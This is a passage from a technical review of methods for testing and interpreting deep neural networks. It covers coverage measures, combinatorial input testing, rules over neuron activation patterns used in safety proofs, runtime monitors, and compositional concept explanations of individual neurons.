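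*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) avoids this problem by correlating the coverage of subsets of test inputs with the number of faults each subset reveals. Coverage was again a poor indicator of faults. The study tested neuron coverage, several refinements of it, most of which are based on the size of each neuron's activation, and two measures that compare a layer's activations with those from the training data. It left out Sun and colleagues' measure that links neurons in neighbouring layers. Neither this study nor that of Harel-Canada and colleagues tested DeepCT's measures, so the two studies are evidence against covering combinations only by analogy.

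In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on tests from DeepHunter, a coverage-driven generator, to see whether such tests make good training material. Higher coverage didn't bring a matching improvement in quality. DeepHunter was also less effective than projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly changes an image in the direction that most increases the network's error.

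A replication by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, again found coverage-driven methods less effective. However, retraining on examples from gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had uncovered. This is a reason to keep coverage-driven methods, because the two approaches seem to find different kinds of faults, which a plain count of faults would not show. Yan et al. (2020) also found that coverage measures based on a network's structure and those based on other properties complement each other.

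### A measure for correlated neurons

Yuan and colleagues responded to the weaknesses of neuron coverage in 2023 with a measure called Neural Coverage (NLC). Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, explain and criticise it. NLC uses the actual activations instead of on-off states, and it takes account of neurons that vary together. For a layer of m neurons, it is

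NLC = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' activations over the test inputs. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The score for the whole network is the sum over all layers.

Although both measures consider pairs of neurons, NLC can rank tests in the opposite order to DeepCT, because NLC increases when two neurons vary together, even if the tests cover fewer combinations of their states. Suppose four tests give two neurons the activations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each neuron has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is 0, so NLC is 0.5/4 = 0.125. If the tests instead give (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 1), the variances stay the same but the covariance rises to 0.25, and NLC doubles to 0.25. DeepCT's dense coverage falls from 100% to 50%, because the two neurons now always match and only two of the four combinations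 occur.

Kim and colleagues object that additional tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the first two tests. Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 10 and −10 gives a final value of 100, while starting with 5 and −5 gives 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers have no target score at which to stop.

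DeepCT's measures don't have these defects. Adding tests never lowers a measure's value, the order of the tests doesn't matter, and the maximum is 100%, though it isn't always attainable. But a measure with these properties may still predict faults poorly.

Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC outperformed other measures, but they judged this by whether it gave higher scores to test sets they considered more diverse. Kim and colleagues reply that diversity and coverage are different, though they accept that NLC could still help guide automatic test generation.

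### Combining properties of the input

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that measures of hidden neurons can also take a lot of effort because developers retrain their models so often. Each new version has different neurons to measure, whereas combinations of input properties remain valid.

CIT4DNN, which Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) present in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, finds these properties automatically. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images into a few numbers and turn such numbers back into images. These numbers are coordinates in a "latent space" and may capture properties such as the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit.

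For digits, Dola and colleagues use nine coordinates and divide each into 20 intervals of equal probability. This gives 20⁹ (512 billion) combinations of intervals across all nine coordinates, but only 84 × 20³ = 672,000 across three at a time. A covering array of 14,658 rows, one per test, includes every three-coordinate combination possible within the most typical 99% of the latent space. The second network turns a point from each row into an image.

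The tester can also generate rare images by restricting the points to a thin shell far from the centre of the latent space. Dola and colleagues did this for five sets of images, using a shell with a total probability of about 1 in 10,000, and counted a fault when two networks disagreed. For the two sets where the output is an angle, disagreement meant angles of opposite sign that differed by more than 5% of the range. The fault rates below are calculated from their counts.

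| Images | Faults per 100 tests, typical images | Faults per 100 tests, rare images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2 | 19.6 |
| Fashion products | 24.4 | 27.0 |
| Digits in street scenes | 18.6 | 24.6 |
| Airport runways | 12.9 | 17.0 |
| Simulated driving | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Rare images revealed more faults in four of the five sets. Coverage can't explain the difference, because the tests in both columns cover every possible combination of three intervals in their region. Some of the extra faults may come from images so odd that they have no correct answer. The method also misses any error that both networks share.

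Another experiment separates coverage from the number of tests. On a different pair of digit classifiers, one covering array revealed 671 faults. Dola and colleagues then generated two sets of tests by rearranging the array's columns, and together these revealed 1,339. One set already reached 100% coverage, so doubling the number of tests nearly doubled the faults found without raising coverage.

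CIT4DNN achieves coverage efficiently. For rare digits, it reached full coverage in 74 seconds with about 16,000 tests, while random sampling drew 1.5 billion points in an hour and reached 88%. But this comparison did not measure faults. A 2022 study by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, which measured coverage in the same kind of latent space, gives better evidence that the combinations themselves matter. Kim and colleagues describe the correlation between that coverage and fault detection as strong, in contrast to most findings about single neurons.

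### Predicting combinations instead of covering them

A latent coordinate doesn't necessarily correspond to anything a person would recognise. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recognisable changes, such as blur, brightness and zoom. A lane-detection system might handle fog or motion blur alone but fail when both occur, which would be an interaction in the sense used for software faults.

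TestifAI tests each image change alone and every pair of changes, then uses these tests to predict the results of larger combinations. With three kinds of change at six levels of severity (including zero), there are 6³ = 216 combinations. One leaves the image unchanged, 15 involve one change, 75 involve two and 125 involve three. TestifAI tests the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predicts the results of the other 125.

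Arif and colleagues want to know, for each combination of changes, what share of inputs the network still classifies correctly. If the changes acted independently, one could multiply their individual shares, so changes with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would together give 0.504. Because changes may interact, Arif and colleagues instead train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the results for single changes and pairs.

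They checked the predictions by running all the combinations on four image tasks and one language task. Over 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true share, but this includes the 91 combinations used to train the random forest. A harder check is the average over the 27 combinations in which all three changes are at least moderately severe, none of which the random forest had seen. The largest error in this average on any task was 10.9 points. The method needed 58% to 83% fewer runs than testing every combination.

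Training on single changes and pairs also gave better predictions than training on the same number of randomly chosen combinations. This is some support for the idea behind combinatorial testing, that small groups account for most effects. But the result concerns average accuracy, which would barely fall if a combination of three changes caused rare but serious errors. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI may be wrong where larger groups have effects that pairs don't reveal.

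The language task used RoBERTa, a 2019 model that is very small by current standards, to judge whether two questions have the same meaning. The changes were synonyms, typing errors and contractions. All predictions for this task were within 5 points of the true values, perhaps because some of the edits hardly affected the model. TestifAI needs only the model's answers, so it could also be applied to larger language models if one can define levels of severity and automatically decide whether an answer is still acceptable.

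Whether higher neuron coverage reveals more faults is still an open question. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, which reviewed 89 papers from 2017 to April 2025, lists the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing among the field's unsolved problems. Little of this literature deals with combinations of neurons. Apart from DeepCT, Arif and colleagues cite only one method that applies combinatorial testing to neuron activations, a 2019 proposal for groups of varying size.

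## On-off patterns of hidden neurons as decision rules

DeepCT records which on-off patterns a set of tests has produced, but it doesn't connect them with the network's output. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, search for patterns that guarantee a particular output. They propose using these patterns as explanations and as steps in proving that a network behaves safely. The method has since become a tool called Prophecy.

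### Rules that link a pattern to an output

A rule has the form

if neurons a, b, … are on and neurons c, d, … are off, then the output has property P.

For a classifier, P is usually the property that the network chooses a certain class. Neurons that the rule doesn't mention may be in either state. The support of a rule is the number of recorded inputs that match its pattern. In the film review network, for example, the output is never positive when h₂ is off, because the output is then −h₁ and activations can't be negative. Three of the four word combinations match this pattern, so the rule's support is 3.

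Gopinath and colleagues use two kinds of rule. An input rule covers some neurons and all the neurons that feed into them, back to the first layer. A layer rule covers only neurons in one layer.

### Why a fixed pattern makes a network linear

DeepCT's solver relies on a ReLU network being linear once its on-off pattern is fixed. The table shows this for the review network when each input can take any value from 0 to 1.

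| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs that produce the pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ = x₂ = 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, but not both 0 | −x₁ − 2x₂ |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 5x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 |
| off | on | none | – |

The formula in the third row comes from −(x₁ + 2x₂) + 6(x₁ + x₂ − 1). In every region, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

Gopinath and colleagues prove the same for deeper networks, layer by layer. If the states in the first layer are fixed, each of its activations is either zero or a linear function of the input. The sums that reach the second layer are then linear too, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The inputs that match such a pattern form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Linear programming can search such a region quickly.

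The drawback is that many regions contain few real inputs. In *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020) grouped MNIST images that produced the same pattern in a network's last hidden layer. If a group contained images with different predicted classes, they split it by the patterns in earlier layers. In three networks with five hidden layers each, the average group had three to five images, though a few groups had up to 2,000. Most misclassified images were alone in their group.

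Layer rules can cover more inputs, because many regions may lead to the same pattern in a later layer. But the network is then no longer linear over all the matching inputs, which makes proofs harder.

### Learning rules and trying to prove them

Layer rules come from data:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the on-off states in one layer, together with the predicted class.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the class from these states. Each fork in the tree depends on whether one neuron is on.
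3. Turn each path through the tree into a rule, and discard it if any recorded input is an exception.
4. Starting with the rules with the most support, have a solver search for any possible input that matches the pattern but gives a different output. If none exists, the rule is proved.
5. If the solver finds an exception, add every neuron in the layer that had the same state for all matching inputs, and try again. If that fails, try the layer's complete pattern for one matching input.

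After step 3, a rule has only statistical support, which can fall well short of proof. In the review network, a tree needs only h₂ to predict whether the output is positive for the four word combinations. The output is positive if h₂ is on and not positive if h₂ is off. Both rules fit all the data, but if the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, only the rule for h₂ being off can be proved. When both inputs are 0.6, h₂ is on but the output is −0.6. Adding h₁ to the first rule doesn't help, because h₁ is also on. But a word is either present or absent, so the solver has rejected a rule that is correct for every real review.

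### Experiments on aircraft and digits

Gopinath and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They analysed one of its 45 networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The network takes a distance, two angles and two speeds as input, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or advice to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

The researchers recorded 384,221 inputs. For "clear of conflict" alone, the tree for the fifth layer produced 834 rules, and the best one matched about 109,000 inputs (28%). The solver couldn't prove this rule in the form the tree had learned. It proved a stricter version in five minutes, but that version fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Fewer might have been enough, because step 5 doesn't look for the smallest set of neurons to add.

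The researchers also derived 3,600 input rules from 5,532 of the matching inputs. The solver proved all the rules, in about a minute each, but each covered only about 1.5 of those inputs on average.

The second test used a small MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons. The training data contain about 6,000 images of each digit.

| Rule | Neurons fixed | Matching images |
|---|---|---|
| Input rule for 9 | all 100 | 1 |
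| Input rule for 6 | 11, in layers 1 and 2 | 3,904 |
| Layer rule for 4 | 7, in layer 6 | 3,078 |
| Layer rule for 6 | 6, in layer 7 | 5,145 |
| Layer rule for 0 | 6, in layer 7 | 5,333 |

So a handful of neurons can identify most images of a digit. The algorithm for input rules calls the solver at every step, so those rules are proved. The layer rules come from decision trees, and Gopinath and colleagues don't list which of these rules the solver confirmed.

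The rules were most clearly useful for proving safety properties. To prove that all inputs in a region A lead to the output B, one can show that A always produces a certain pattern and that the pattern always leads to B. This reduced the proof time for one ACAS Xu property from 31 minutes to 7. A variant of the method, with many checks running in parallel, proved another property in just over three hours, while the solver had failed to prove it within 12.

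Unproved rules can also save computing time. On a larger MNIST network, Gopinath and colleagues skipped the remaining layers whenever an image matched a sufficiently reliable rule. This cut computing time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

### One pattern for a whole class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) look for a single pattern per class across all layers. The pattern includes every neuron that is in the same state, on or off, for at least a chosen share of that class's training images. Lowering this share adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it. The table shows the results for the digit 1 on MNIST.

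| Share required | Matching test images of 1 (out of 1,135) | Matching images of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

For the 99% pattern, a solver proved that the network classifies every possible matching input as a 1, so this one proof covers 84% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, no neuron pattern was common to all training images of a class. Even with the 90% pattern and a limit of 0.12 on the change to each pixel, the solver succeeded for only three of seven images, and it checked only one wrong class for each.

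These patterns contain many unnecessary neurons. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove neurons as long as the solver can still prove the result. In one ACAS Xu scenario, this raised the proved share of the "weak left" region from 26% to 32%. For the image classifier VGG-19, the solver still could not handle the smaller patterns. The researchers left the meaning of individual neurons to future work.

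### Is a true rule an explanation?

The best example of a readable explanation comes from ACAS Xu. Gopinath and colleagues (2019) took an input that matched a rule in the second layer and looked for measurements they could ignore without losing the guarantee. Neither speed mattered when the other aircraft was far away, directly behind the drone and flying in almost the opposite direction, which makes sense because the two aircraft are moving apart. Experts on the system confirmed that this was correct and new to them. But the explanation mentions only distances and angles, not neurons.

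With 784 pixels, such a description is unreadable. Gopinath and colleagues instead generated new images that satisfy a rule. The images for a layer rule showed the same digit in different handwriting. The researchers suggest that developers could study these images to see what influenced the decision, but they didn't test this with people.

A rule is also only one of many sufficient conditions. An input can match a different rule in each layer, and if two neurons always have the same state, the tree may pick either. The neurons in a proved rule don't have to affect the output. Suppose the review network had a third neuron, h₃, that copied h₂ but had an outgoing weight of zero. The rule "If h₃ is off, the output is never positive" would be provable, yet removing h₃ would not change the output. Layer rules therefore don't always identify influential neurons, although Gopinath and colleagues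 suggest using them for this.

A rule may also be little more than a restatement of the output. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, replace on-off states with thresholds and restrict proofs to the ranges of pixel values and activations found in the matching training images. The solver took 15 seconds to prove a rule with 12 conditions for the digit 5, and the rule covered 78% of the test images of 5 without an error. However, the rule concerns a final layer of ten neurons, apparently one per digit. It requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and eight of the other nine to be below 1,800, so in effect, the network answers 5 when 5 has a high score and most other digits have lower ones.

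For a rule about the digit 2 with 15 on-off conditions in the previous layer, the solver excluded six of the nine other digits but ran out of time on the other three.

### Rules about features that people can name

One response is to replace the predicted class with a human-labelled feature of the input, such as a circle in a digit. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, repeated earlier work of this kind on new data. They measured precision (the share of images matching the rule that have the feature) and recall (the share of images with the feature that match the rule). On MNIST, the best rules had an average precision of 99.6% and a recall of 60.3%.

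The earlier work shows why test data matter. One rule for a network that tracks runway centre lines matched only five training images. It held for all five but had a precision of 0% on test images.

Formica and colleagues think the rules are compact enough that engineers can probably interpret them. But the MNIST rules have 23 conditions on average, and the rule for a circle has 52 and finds only 30% of the circles. Each rule describes a named feature using neurons that have no names. Six of the ten rules for single digits also begin by requiring a high value from the final-layer neuron with that digit's number, as the Prophecy rule for 5 does.

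In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) join up to ten rules with "or". The rules are paths of the same tree, so no image can match two of them, and their recalls add up. Joining the rules raised recall on test images by 26% on MNIST and 31% on images of lymphoma tissue, and lowered precision by less than 1%. But ten MNIST rules of average length have more than 200 conditions combined.

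The evidence for larger models is weak. Gopinath and colleagues (2025) applied Prophecy to CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that matches images with captions, to predict when it would confuse cars and trucks. They see potential in the results. Judging from their percentages, the test set had 100 images that CLIP classified correctly and 49 that it didn't. Of the 103 images that matched the rule for correct answers, CLIP classified 69 correctly, or 67.0%. It classified 67.1% of all the test images correctly, so matching the rule made a correct answer no more likely. With 263,168 activations per image and only about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find rules that fit by chance.

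### Monitoring a network in use

On-off patterns can also serve as a warning system. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, store the patterns of all correctly classified training images for each class, then add patterns that differ from these in a few neurons. With 64 neurons and up to two differences allowed, each original pattern covers 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 patterns, including itself. They keep the whole set in a binary decision diagram, a compact way to store many on-off combinations. If a new input's pattern is not in the set for its predicted class, the monitor raises an alarm. An alarm means the pattern is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show what is unusual about the input.

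*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record the range that its activation falls into. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview, the number of differing bits then no longer reflects how far apart two activations are. For example, if 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four successive ranges, the neighbours 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in one. The overview also reports that a later detector based on simple on-off patterns outperformed other techniques at recognising inputs unlike the training data.

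Prophecy's rules can predict errors directly. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) learned rules in every layer for correct and incorrect outputs, then combined the layers' votes on each new input. They compared this with two other tools on images and tables of data. DeepInfer, which works backwards through the network to derive conditions on the input, generally did best, but only Prophecy handled both types of data without modification. Two of the study's four authors had helped develop Prophecy, so they had no obvious reason to favour DeepInfer.

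## Describing one neuron by a logical combination of concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes when a single neuron is active by combining named concepts, whereas Prophecy's rules combine unnamed neurons. In the film review network, "never" OR "fails" describes exactly when h₁ is active, and "never" AND "fails" describes exactly when h₂ is. In a trained network, a formula usually fits only roughly, so Mu and Andreas search for the one that fits best.

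### Scoring formulas by overlap

The method builds on Network Dissection, a 2017 technique that gives each neuron the single concept that matches it best. Both techniques need images in which people have labelled the pixels with concepts such as "water" or "blue". The neurons come from a convolutional network, an image classifier in which each neuron produces a map of activations across the image instead of one number. Mu and Andreas enlarge this map to the size of the image and count the neuron as firing wherever its activation is among its highest 0.5% over all images. They then compare these pixels with the pixels where a formula is true:

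IoU = (pixels where the neuron fires and the formula is true) / (pixels where at least one of the two holds)

IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two never coincide.

One of the neurons they found fires for water that isn't blue. Here are made-up counts for such a neuron in a set of 1,000 pixels:

| Pixels | Number | Neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| water, not blue | 50 | 40 |
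| water, blue | 50 | 5 |
| river, not blue | 40 | 30 |
| river, blue | 20 | 5 |
| everything else | 840 | 20 |

The neuron fires at 100 pixels. "Water" is true at 100 pixels, and the neuron fires at 45 of them, so the concept's IoU is 45/(100 + 100 − 45) = 0.29. For "water OR river", the IoU is 80/(100 + 160 − 80) = 0.44, and for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", it is 70/(100 + 90 − 70) = 0.58. Excluding blue pixels loses ten correct matches but removes 60 false ones.

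Trying every formula would take too long, because 1,105 concepts, joined one at a time by AND, OR or AND NOT, give about 12 billion formulas of three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search. They score all single concepts and keep the ten best, then extend each of these with every other concept, which gives about 33,000 new formulas. They again keep the ten best, and repeat the process until the formulas reach a length chosen in advance.

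### Neurons in an image classifier

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and streets. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including "pitch" and "tennis court" but excluding football fields, raised this to 0.17 and showed that the neuron fires for sports fields in general.

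The researchers then inspected a random sample of 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. In 50 of these, the concepts had related names, such as different kinds of tower. In 28, the concepts shared only a visual pattern. For example, Mu and Andreas concluded that a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails. The other ten fired for a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 40 neurons (31%) were polysemantic, meaning that they fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

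These shares apply only to the strongest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each. By their count, which they call subjective, about 85% of neurons fired for unrelated concepts somewhere in the full range. One neuron's formulas included windmills, closets and amusement parks. Which concepts count as unrelated is debatable, and Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in 2026 that most neurons have one main function.

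### Shortcuts in a language network

The second network Mu and Andreas studied was a small one for natural language inference. Given two sentences, it predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Here a neuron has one activation per pair of sentences and counts as firing if that activation is above zero. The concepts are the presence of common words and parts of speech in each sentence, and the share of words the sentences have in common.

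Many neurons followed crude rules. One fired mainly when the second sentence contained "nobody", with an IoU of 0.465, and it favoured the answer "contradiction". Another responded when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second.

Mu and Andreas also measured how accurate each network was on the inputs that made a given neuron fire. In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network, it tended to be lower (a correlation of −0.60). Their explanation is that rules about single words are too simple for judging whether one sentence implies another, so a neuron well described by such a rule is probably a shortcut. These correlations don't show that the neurons caused the difference in accuracy, because some neurons may fire for easier inputs.

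### Longer formulas fit better by construction

Raising the length limit can't lower the best possible IoU, because all the shorter formulas remain available. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can inflate the score artificially. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) notes that the maximum would approach 1 without a limit. The rise from 0.059 to 0.099 is therefore weak evidence that neurons respond to logical combinations.

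The formulas also leave most of the firing unexplained. In La Rosa and colleagues' experiments, formulas of three concepts covered on average only 15% of the pixels where a neuron fired strongly.

A high score may not mean much either. A formula that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of inputs that make the neuron fire. This share is only 0.005 for the image neurons, so even an IoU of 0.059 is well above it, but it can be large in the language network. One neuron there had an IoU of 0.586 for a formula that requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Nearly all sentence pairs probably meet these conditions, so the score may mainly reflect that the neuron fires for more than half of them. Mu and Andreas call this neuron's role unclear.

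When La Rosa and colleagues applied their method to untrained networks, they got formulas such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey" for every range of activations. In a trained ResNet-18, 93% of the formulas for the weakest activations were of this kind. Yet the weakest activations had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest.

One reply to the length objection is that the gains in the image network levelled off after ten concepts, although in the language network they continued past 30. Mu and Andreas also report that 97% of the three-concept formulas were unique to one neuron, compared with 42% of single concepts. But with billions of formulas available, few neurons would share one anyway. Most later work limits formulas to three concepts, which reduces the problem. Testing a description on images not used in the search is a more direct check.

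### Dependence on the search and the labels

Beam search may also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin find the best formula of up to three concepts by calculating the highest score any extension of a partial formula could reach, then dropping partial formulas that can't lead to a better score than the best found so far. On the hardest set of images, this took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. Beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, but the scores differed little. For the affected ResNet-18 neurons, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search's formulas and 0.077 with the optimal ones.

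However, formulas with similar scores can differ in meaning. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two have the same IoU because the images include no ball pits in dining rooms. The first formula implies that the neuron would not respond to a ball pit in a dining room, which nobody has tested.

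A formula can contain only concepts that someone has labelled. "Vertical rails" was not a label, so Mu and Andreas had to infer it from a cradle, a bus and a fire escape. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, adds that the method needs labelled image regions and mainly suits convolutional networks.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, also by La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), removes the need for human labelling. The user lists any concepts of interest, and a second neural network marks where they appear. On ResNet-18, the average IoU was close to that for human labels, at 0.212 versus 0.219 for the weakest activations and 0.079 versus 0.070 for the strongest. However, the second network's mistakes can end up in the explanation.

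### Concept induction

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, treat each description as a hypothesis and check it on new images. They study a layer of 64 neurons in a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, they collect positive examples, which activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and negative examples, which activate it to at most 20%. They then use concept induction, a technique from formal logic, to search a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia for a description that fits the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. Each description is one concept or two joined by AND, such as "mountain, bushes". Unlike Mu and Andreas, they use only which objects an image contains, not where the objects are.

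Neuron 1 was labeled "crosswalk". The researchers downloaded 233 new images by searching for this word and used 186 for a first check. The neuron fired for 88.7% of these, above the 80% required to confirm a label. In a second check, it fired for 43 of the other 47 images (91%), but for 29% of images found with other labels. According to the paper, these counts cover activations of at least 80% of the maximum, which would be 8.72. But the average activation for the 47 images was 4.17, so the counts must include weaker activations.

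The new images were essential. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues list labels for 50 neurons. Every label classified over 96% of the original examples correctly, yet only 20 passed the first check. The label "paper towels, jar" scored 99.9%, but none of the new images for it made the neuron fire. One likely reason for the high scores is that negative examples far outnumber positive ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a label that fits no image would score 99%.

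For 19 of the 20 confirmed labels, all except "building", activations were significantly higher for images of the concept than for other images. A neuron can show a significant difference and still be an unreliable detector. The neuron for "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a road) fired for 97.5% of the matching images but also for 85.4% of the others.

The researchers compared these labels with those from OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 and from CLIP-Dissect, which chooses from 20,000 common English words. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) reports part of this comparison, and Dalal and colleagues report all of it. GPT-4's labels passed both checks for 25 neurons, compared with 19 for concept induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect. But concept induction had the most distinct labels among these, with 18, compared with 14 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect.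 Many of GPT-4's labels, such as "Kitchen" and "Bathroom", were scenes that the network had learned to classify. In a separate study that asked what distinguished two sets of images, people found GPT-4's answers more meaningful than those from concept induction, and human answers better than both.

### Error margins and groups of neurons

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measures how often a neuron fires when its concept is absent. The rate depends on the activation threshold. The neuron labelled "crosswalk" fired for 28.2% of images of other things, but exceeded 40% of its maximum activation for only 1.5%.

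They treat this rate as a margin of error. The "buffet" neuron's activation exceeds 20% of its maximum for 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they conclude that at most about 12.4% of its detections are wrong. That doesn't follow, because the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet and the activation exceeds the threshold for all 10. It also exceeds the threshold for about 123 of the other 990 images, so about 92% of the detections are wrong.

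The researchers also compared the rates with those for 1,050 images from ADE20K, the dataset they had used to train the network. They report that the margins hold or improve, based on significant differences in 72 of 132 comparisons. But in some of these comparisons, the margins got worse. At the 40% threshold, the rate for the crosswalk neuron rose from 1.5% to 9.8%. At the 60% threshold, 11 of the 23 significant differences were increases.

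Groups of neurons can be more specific, but 64 neurons have 2⁶⁴ possible subsets. The researchers therefore tested only groups of neurons with related labels. The table shows some of the results for skyscrapers.

| Neurons that must all fire | Skyscraper images (%) | Other images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4 | 54.9 |
| 22, 54 | 97.2 | 47.4 |
| 22, 54, 63 | 95.4 | 29.1 |
| 22, 26, 54, 63 | 80.6 | 13.1 |

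Requiring another neuron to fire can't raise either percentage, so some drop in false alarms is expected. But false alarms fell by about three-quarters, while correct detections fell by only a fifth. On ADE20K, all four neurons fired together for 3.0% of images without a skyscraper. This is good evidence that some groups identify a concept better than any of their members.

The gain would be larger if the neurons' false alarms overlapped less. Separately, neurons 22, 54 and 63 fired for 54.9%, 70.4% and 51.6% of the other images. All three fired together for 29.1% of those images, compared with the roughly 20% expected if their false alarms were independent. Choosing groups by their labels also excludes any group of neurons with unrelated labels.

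### Does the neuron affect the output?

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that Mu and Andreas relate the neuron only to the input, so it is unclear how much the neuron affects the output. The same objection applies to concept induction. For example, the disconnected copy of h₂ in the review network would have a perfect formula but no effect on the output. Mu and Andreas also warn against relying on such formulas as proof of causation.

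Even the link between the input and the neuron is partly a correlation. To test it, La Rosa and colleagues hid everything in an image except the region a label describes, then compared the neuron's activations before and after. A similarity of 1 means the pattern of activations did not change. The average was 0.57 for three-concept formulas and 0.62 for single concepts, so the longer formulas did no better here despite their higher IoU. But the comparison favours single concepts, because many of them were whole scenes, for which masking hides little or nothing.

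Mu and Andreas have a partial answer on the output. The neurons they studied are in the last hidden layer, so the outgoing weights show which answers each one supports. They used the formulas and weights to edit inputs by hand and fool the networks:

- The neuron for water that isn't blue supports the class "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto", in several other networks as well.
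- A neuron that supports "clean room" also fires for igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", but only in the network they had studied.
- The language network correctly judged that "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" implies "The ladies are cooking". When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", it answered "contradiction".

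These hand-picked examples show that the formulas can help predict mistakes, but they don't prove that the chosen neuron is responsible, because editing an input changes many neurons at once. To test whether it is, one would have to restore that neuron alone, as one would for DeepCT's pairs.

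## Fault-location methods that explain decisions by feature combinations

Mu and Andreas chose their edits to images and sentences by hand. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, and its partners have looked for a systematic way to find the input features behind a decision. Their methods use only inputs and outputs, not hidden neurons. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) places both this work and research on hidden layers in the tradition of combinatorial testing, which compares sets of combinations instead of probability distributions.

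### Finding the cause of a failed test

When a test fails, any of the many feature combinations in it could be responsible. The basic way to locate the fault is to list every combination in the failing tests and cross off those that also occur in a passing test.

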